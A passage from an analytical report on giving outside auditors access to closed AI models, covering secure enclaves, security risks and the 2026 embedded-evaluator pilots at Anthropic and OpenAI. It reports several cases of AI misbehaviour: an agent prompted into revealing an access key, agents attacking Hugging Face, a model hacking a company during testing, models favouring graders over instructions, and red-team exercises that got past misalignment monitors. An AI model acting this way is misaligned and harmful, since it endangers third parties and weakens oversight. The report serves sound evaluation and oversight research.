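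### Protected hardware

Some processors can run programs in a trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, a sealed-off part of memory that even the machine's owner can't read. The developer could load encrypted weights into it and the auditor encrypted test cases, and neither would see the other's material. The processor can also sign a record of which program it ran on which file. It identifies the file by a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

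In principle, the auditor could run any interpretability method inside, but both sides would have to agree on the program and on which results it could release. Those results could still leak information if they were too detailed. Highly skilled attackers might also learn something from the processor's timing or power use.

This design offers the best protection against tampering, but the signed record shows only which file the auditor tested, not whether customers are using the same file.

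In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called secure enclaves the most promising way to protect a model during remote study, but they didn't know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that such tools probably needed to become more efficient and less troublesome before anyone could rely on them at scale. Purely mathematical protections were further off. Homomorphic encryption, which performs calculations on data without decrypting it, was far from ready for modern language models. A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the model, but nobody had shown that this worked for the largest models. It also couldn't show that the calculation was a good test.

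### The security case against access

Hurel and colleagues wrote their framework for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It drew on 39 experts, including staff at frontier developers, and Google supported the project. The framework rates how much each kind of access would add to each kind of risk. The table gives the ratings for the three kinds of access that matter most to interpretability.

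| Risk | Prompts and replies | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Learning enough to build a similar model | Low | Medium | N/A |
| Tampering with the model | N/A | N/A | High |
| Getting past safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Use of the model to cause harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
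| Stolen login details | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that continues after it should end | Medium | N/A | High |

These ratings come from expert judgement, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. The categories are also broad. "Reading internals" covers both activations and weights, and its rating for theft is high largely because someone could copy the weights. "Changing internals" covers both steering and permanent changes such as removing safety controls. An interface that returned one layer's activations, or applied a steering direction and discarded it after the run, would avoid many of the dangers behind the high ratings. The framework is therefore stronger evidence against handing over weights than against limited remote study. Hurel and colleagues want controls that match the kind of access rather than a general refusal.

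The best example of a leak from outside access is Meta's LLaMA model. In February 2023 Meta distributed copies to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Attackers also target auditors. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents in August. In one, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server in March, using an app largely written by AI. A flaw in the app silently disabled the login check. An attacker found the server, prompted an agent to reveal its access key and used about $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks. The key worked only for public models. The developer had given METR the credits for free, and METR normally uses so much computing that the extra use didn't stand out.

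In May, attackers used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into revealing their logins. Around the same time, METR's public viewer for test transcripts had a bug that could expose unpublished data. The viewer's database was supposed to hold nothing sensitive but accidentally included outputs from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had briefly probed the same part of the system, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or reached any private data.

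METR was reasonably careful by the standards of the field. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026), published a month before the theft, describes animal codenames for unreleased models, limits on which programs staff computers can run, and rules that let only the researchers evaluating a model see its outputs. In March, the attacker got in through a personal server outside those controls. The damage stayed small because METR had kept the researcher away from sensitive models. In May, that separation had partly failed, and METR was lucky.

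Supporters of access can accept this and still argue that good design would limit the harm. If the stolen key had opened an interface to a closed model's internals, with a limit of one gigabyte a day, three weeks of theft would have yielded at most 21 gigabytes, about 1% of the two-terabyte model in the earlier example. A spending or request limit would probably have revealed the theft sooner, and METR has since added alerts for unusual use.

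Employees can also steal secrets. Hurel and colleagues cite a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing details of the company's AI computing systems. A reply to *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 forum post, argues that developers will increasingly want systems that stay safe even if an attacker gains an employee's access. Once a company has built such systems for its own staff, opening them to outsiders should be easier. If there are far fewer outsiders than employees, the total risk need not rise much. This is plausible, but it depends on developers building those systems, which outsiders can't make them do.

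A model under test could also harm someone else, as in the incident that Meta disclosed. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes Meta's explanation that a mistake by its outside tester, Irregular, gave the model access to the internet. The incident is a good reason for strict controls on cybersecurity tests, but it is less relevant to a study of activations, which can use saved conversations and needn't give the model any tools.

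The cost of security may be a bigger obstacle for small research groups. Hurel and colleagues suggest checking an evaluator's security before granting access. METR responded to its incidents by hiring a security lead and planning to hire more staff, and METR's *Updates* reports that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. A university team with two doctoral students could not do the same. If every outsider had to meet METR's standard, access might go only to a few large auditors. Bucknall and Trager's proposal to give more trusted researchers deeper access would have the same effect unless someone else, such as a public research service, handled security for smaller groups.

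### One request from start to finish

Suppose a developer reports that its probe catches 90% of a closed model's lies and flags 5% of honest answers. An outside auditor would need little of the developer's secret material to test this claim.

| Item | What one side must share | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Permission to prompt the exact version, and a hash of its file | Weights and design |
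| Activations | Nothing | All of them |
| The probe | The layer and words it reads, its threshold, a hash, and a score for each conversation | The probe's own weights |
| The probe's training examples | The kinds of lie they cover, and a check that none appear in the new test | Most of the examples |
| The model's training | Whether the developer trained the model to lower the probe's scores | Most other details |
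| The auditor's test cases | The text of each conversation | Which answers are lies, until all the scores are in |

The developer would first commit to its probe and threshold by hashing them, so that the auditor could check later that neither had changed. The auditor would then create the hidden test cases by prompting the model for honest answers and lies, and send the developer the conversations in random order.

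A simple probe calculates

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* holds the probe's weights, *b* is a constant and *s* is the score. Only *s* has to leave the developer's machines. If the probe reads 10,000 numbers for each of 100 words, then 1,000 conversations involve a billion activations, but the auditor receives just 1,000 scores. The auditor needs the individual scores because an average would hide which kinds of lie the probe misses and how the error rates change with the threshold.

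It matters that the developer chose *w*, because if the auditor could submit any probe, each score would give one equation about *h*. For a single word, 10,000 well-chosen probes would reveal all the activations. Letting an auditor train a new probe therefore requires more trust, or stricter limits, than letting them test an existing one. The developer could add random noise to the scores, as Tlaie and Farrell suggest for evaluation results in general, but too much noise would make a good probe look worse than it is.

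The developer could still cheat. It might have another AI model read the conversations, guess which answers are lies and present the guesses as probe scores. To discourage this, the auditor could wait until all the scores had arrived, choose 100 conversations at random, and have the developer run them again on protected hardware or in front of the auditor. If the developer had falsified 5% of the scores, the chance of catching at least one would be

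1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%.

The auditor would also want evidence that customers use the same model the auditor tested. They could send identical prompts to the public service and to the tested version, with random variation turned off, and compare the replies. The developer would need to explain any mismatch. Matching replies would be evidence that the versions are the same, but not proof, since they might differ only on prompts the auditor hadn't tried.

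If the probe caught only 60% of the new lies, the auditor could report that the developer's figure did not hold for those lies, but could not tell why from the scores. The auditor would need activations or permission to run their own code to find out whether another layer carries a clearer signal. They would need to steer the model to find out whether it uses the signal when it lies. If the agreement covered only the original test, only the developer could investigate these questions.

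## What outside evaluators were allowed to see and publish

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the same access as employees. The agreements that followed are the best evidence so far on whether outsiders can closely examine a closed model's development and still publish what they think.

### What evaluators had before

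METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June shows what an evaluator could expect before the promises. METR could prompt the final model and a "railfree" version and read the raw chain of thought (METR, 2026). OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. METR stated this at the top of the post, so readers could at least take it into account.

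The four developers covered in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had similar control over it. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and each developer approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

Tests of a finished model also come late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a developer is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo gives the example of OpenAI's AI agents attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

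### The September pledges

Amodei made the first pledge in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to giving a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He compared its members to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded with a similar promise on 12 September.

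Taken literally, employee-like access would settle much of the argument about interpretability, because it would let outsiders read and change a model's activations, as some employees can. The White House accord is much weaker. It commits companies to working with outside auditors or evaluators but doesn't specify what they may see.

OpenAI published its principles for outside assessment ten days after Altman's pledge. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles centre on safety claims, which are specific statements about a model that evidence can test, with their assumptions and limits spelled out. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing a risk adequately. Assessors would check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards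 deception. OpenAI proposed grey-box access for tests of safeguards. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also has evaluators confirm or refute a developer's claims. This makes it harder for the developer to reinterpret its claims after the results are in. But whoever writes the claims decides much of what the evaluators will examine. If a developer never claims that its model lacks hidden goals, for example, evaluators have no such claim to refute. Apollo considers its principles a minimum and warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

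### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR this kind of access. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) describes their access to internal tools and systems as almost equal to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment team. That is close to the parity with internal evaluators that Apollo had asked for.

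Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive information but can't veto its conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). METR had asked for this change in March, when Anthropic could still block a whole review.

METR used the new terms within three weeks, in its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

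METR also disclosed that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. This ambiguity makes the redactions a bigger problem, because another expert might reach a different conclusion, but no expert outside the two organisations can see the evidence. Readers would lose less by relying on a trustworthy person's account if the documents plainly showed, for example, that a company broke a rule.

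Despite the redactions, an important finding reached the public. METR's conclusion that AI was significantly speeding up Anthropic's model development led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

METR's independence is disputed. Shortly after Amodei's pledge, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it gave them. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would normally count as having a conflict of interest.

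Gyges is right that the comparison with bank supervisors is misleading, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor and METR can't penalise Anthropic. The charge that METR can't be a meaningful check is less convincing, because METR had already publicly called Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate while depending on the company for access. But METR and Anthropic do have social ties, and sharing an office could strengthen them.

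Money is less of a problem with METR than in the Accenture agreement, but METR acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and tokens, which let it use their models for free in its evaluations, research and engineering.

### Four pilots at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. The table compares them with METR's work at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Planned output |
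|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's assessment of risk | Close to that of the internal risk team | Published risk assessments, with some redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring records, some researchers | Two public reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sampling from checkpoints, training and test transcripts, monitoring records | An alignment assessment, then provisionally a test of monitoring |
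| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's alignment tests catch problems such as deception | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests and transcripts, safety-case documents | One public report, limited to released models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform | Findings for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

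Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, so this is the stage of training when it might learn to cheat. None of these evaluators could have studied this stage by testing only a finished model.

The pilots also allow much more time than earlier outside tests. Transluce has six weeks and Apollo has four months with a team of six, while outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

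Access to internals is less clear. The access listed for Apollo, METR and Transluce includes checkpoints, chains of thought or transcripts, but not activations. The terms may still allow access to activations, since OpenAI promised Apollo the tools and computing power it needs for independent testing, and Transluce can use some of its own tools. But an evaluator that can only prompt checkpoints can't examine their internals, even if it has twenty of them.

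Transluce has published the most detailed terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under these terms, the non-profit accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

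If the two sides disagree, Transluce can bypass its contacts and take the matter to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report, so a damaging finding would reach people who could act on it even if the public never saw it.

The most serious restriction is that Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but cannot publish any results about it. If OpenAI's tests worked well on every released model but failed to detect deception in the internal one, Transluce's public report could describe only the successes. The report could be accurate and still omit the case that Apollo considers most dangerous, a misaligned model at work inside the company.

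METR has more freedom to choose its questions than a contractor usually would. It can set its own priorities within the training run it and OpenAI have agreed on, and revise its searches and experiments as it learns more. According to the OpenAI text Mowshowitz quotes, METR will look for failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed, which goes beyond checking claims OpenAI has already made.

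### Goodfire's access and its independence

Goodfire is the only one of the four whose announced task is to study model internals. Its interpretability researchers will work inside OpenAI and analyse models with the company's own platform. If independent auditors are going to produce interpretability findings about closed frontier models, this pilot should be the leading example.

But OpenAI names its own researchers as the primary audience for Goodfire's findings. Those researchers will use the findings to make safety improvements, while Goodfire publishes "learnings and findings" as the work progresses. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes the extra help on interpretability.

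The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. That suggests Goodfire's leaders were not simply trying to please OpenAI, but the possibility of another offer would still give its owners a reason to stay on good terms. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, has also invested in Goodfire, which is looking inside OpenAI's models. Anthropic's own standard says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the developer they evaluate, but that rule doesn't cover a developer that has invested in an evaluator.

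These ties create conflicting incentives over whether a finding should flatter OpenAI. But OpenAI as a possible buyer, Anthropic as a backer and Goodfire as a seller of tools would all like the platform to be worth a lot. A finding that the platform caught a serious flaw would help Goodfire's business, unless it also showed that an ordinary probe would have caught the flaw just as easily. Google DeepMind's experience with sparse autoencoders shows that this can happen. The most likely bias is therefore towards overrating the method, rather than declaring the model safe.

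Goodfire has some independence in choosing its questions. It brings its own tools and expertise, so OpenAI does not dictate every method. But the announced objective is to help with training runs, and it doesn't give Goodfire a particular claim by OpenAI to confirm or refute, whereas Apollo has one.

Goodfire's position is weakest on publication because it has promised to publish findings as they come without specifying which ones. Selective reporting would therefore be as hard to detect as in a developer's system card. Apollo, by contrast, has committed to two reports that will describe its methods, its limitations and the questions it could not assess.

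Of the four kinds of producer, Goodfire is therefore closest to a contractor. A contractor with deep access may discover things that no outside auditor could, but readers should treat Goodfire's published results as developer findings made with outside expertise until someone else checks them.

OpenAI already has people on site who could repeat one of Goodfire's experiments. It could let Apollo or METR do so on cases they choose, and report the result under their stronger publication terms. One of the four claims Apollo will assess is that reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. Monitoring the chain of thought can't fully test this claim, because a model may not write such reasoning down. Goodfire's tools might show whether anything relevant appears in the activations.

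### Employee-like access without Slack

Critics soon complained that the pilots fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo's team may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

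Von Arx values conversations because employees "help you find your blind spots". An evaluator can request a document only if it knows or suspects the document exists. METR learned about a missing survey answer at Anthropic because the company volunteered the information, but an ordinary employee might also mention something like that in casual conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" that its researchers use.

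The pilots give evaluators much more access than OpenAI gave METR in June, but not employee-like access. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to employee-like access. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge.

OpenAI also has a legitimate reason for some of these limits. Slack contains personal messages, commercial plans and product secrets unrelated to safety, and an attacker who stole an assessor's login could read them all. But the company could address this by giving assessors access only to the channels where staff discuss training and safety, or by searching for terms that the assessors supply.

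### Apollo's complaint about scope

The disagreement sharpened in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was limiting the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He added that OpenAI was disappointed by what it saw as an attempt to influence its decision while discussions were still going on.

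Nightingale sided with Apollo. It concluded in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and not enough for Apollo to assess the claims it was supposed to.

The announcement left room for this dispute because OpenAI promised "selected" models and checkpoints and "relevant" training data without publicly settling who would decide what qualified. Chen's phrase "initial access" suggests that more may follow. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had said earlier that the pilot did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

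The scope matters a great deal for one of Apollo's four claims, that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer. An invented example shows why. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that exactly one of ten parts of a model's training created such an incentive, and that each part is equally likely to be the bad one. Apollo examines one part with a perfect method and finds nothing. The chance that a bad part exists is then

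(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) = 28%.

The reader has learned almost nothing. If Apollo could examine nine of the ten parts and found nothing, the chance would fall to about 4%.

Even a narrow assessment could refute the claim by finding a single bad incentive. But limiting the scope favours OpenAI, even if nobody intends it to, because it makes a bad result less likely and careless readers may think a clean result covers more than it does.

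The episode also counts slightly in favour of the agreement, because Apollo was able to complain in public while its staff were still negotiating. An evaluator under June's non-disclosure terms might not have dared to. No law obliges OpenAI to invite Apollo back, so whether the complaint harms Apollo will become clearer if the company extends the pilots.

### The right to report what was withheld

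All of these agreements let the developer keep some evidence secret. Their main safeguard is that the evaluator may tell readers that evidence is being withheld, which Apollo Research calls "meta-transparency". Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats OpenAI's consent to such disclosures as an essential part of their agreement.

The evaluators' publication rights differ in detail. METR can disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo can explain how redactions affect both its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. OpenAI is not allowed to ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

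Apollo must meet an extra condition before publishing anything it learns from employees: either OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a training run had penalised the model for writing about cheating, for example, Apollo would have to find the record of that penalty or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest misunderstandings, but it lets the company delay or weaken a true account that exists only in people's memories.

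Transluce will describe its conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum on the minimum conditions under which outside evaluators should operate. A common standard would help readers compare agreements that currently use different words for similar restrictions. Readers could more easily see, for instance, that one evaluator could publish on internal models and another could not. But Transluce has not promised that the pilot satisfies every condition in AEF-1. The standard can make poor terms more visible, but it can't force a developer to offer better ones.

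A redaction could easily remove the details readers need to judge an interpretability finding. Suppose an evaluator reports that a probe found no deception, and the developer removes the layer, the threshold and the training examples as trade secrets. Even if the evaluator said that it had seen these details and that they were withheld, readers would not know what share of lies the probe catches. An agreement could solve much of this problem by guaranteeing that the evaluator can publish error rates, which reveal little about how a model works.

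### The Hugging Face investigation

After an incident, an outside investigator has to work out what happened from what the developer preserves and shares. In July METR set out the questions such an investigation should answer, the access it might need and how to share the findings. It later published its own inquiry into the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. This partly answers Holz's objection that outsiders had no way to verify such incidents.

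METR describes a "brief" investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. An investigator can study all three in transcripts, which record what the agents did and what they wrote to themselves and one another. Transcripts are much less useful for explaining why training produced agents that would act this way. That requires earlier checkpoints and training records, and perhaps activations if the agents had motives they didn't write down. Apollo's and METR's pilots at OpenAI cover some of this, though for models and training runs that OpenAI has agreed to open.

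Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face about the company becoming an evaluator. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face has little reason to be lenient about safety after a frontier developer's agents attacked it, but it also has a commercial interest in open models.

### What the evaluators have published

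Most of the results so far come from METR. Its publications include a test of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report and the assessment of research acceleration. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with similar success.

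The results of these two exercises are among the year's most persuasive outside findings, partly because they need little interpretation. If an evaluator gets past a monitor, the monitor has a flaw, regardless of who paid for the test or what the evaluator hoped to find. The exercises also suggest that one or two skilled people with inside access can find flaws in three weeks that a company's own staff missed.

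Apollo's earlier joint research with OpenAI also depended on access to models during training. It found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what they think a grader wants over the user's instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. An outsider with only the released model could not have observed this change.

None of METR's summaries of its recent work mentions activations, and the evaluators mostly describe evidence from behaviour, transcripts, documents and interviews. The agreements have shown that outsiders can work inside a frontier developer and publish conclusions it might not like. But under these agreements, no evaluator free to report without the developer's approval has yet published an interpretability finding about a closed frontier model.

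The OpenAI pilots are too recent to have changed this. Transluce's six-week pilot was not due to begin until early December, and Apollo was still negotiating the scope of its pilot that month. Transluce and OpenAI intend to conduct a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the terms.
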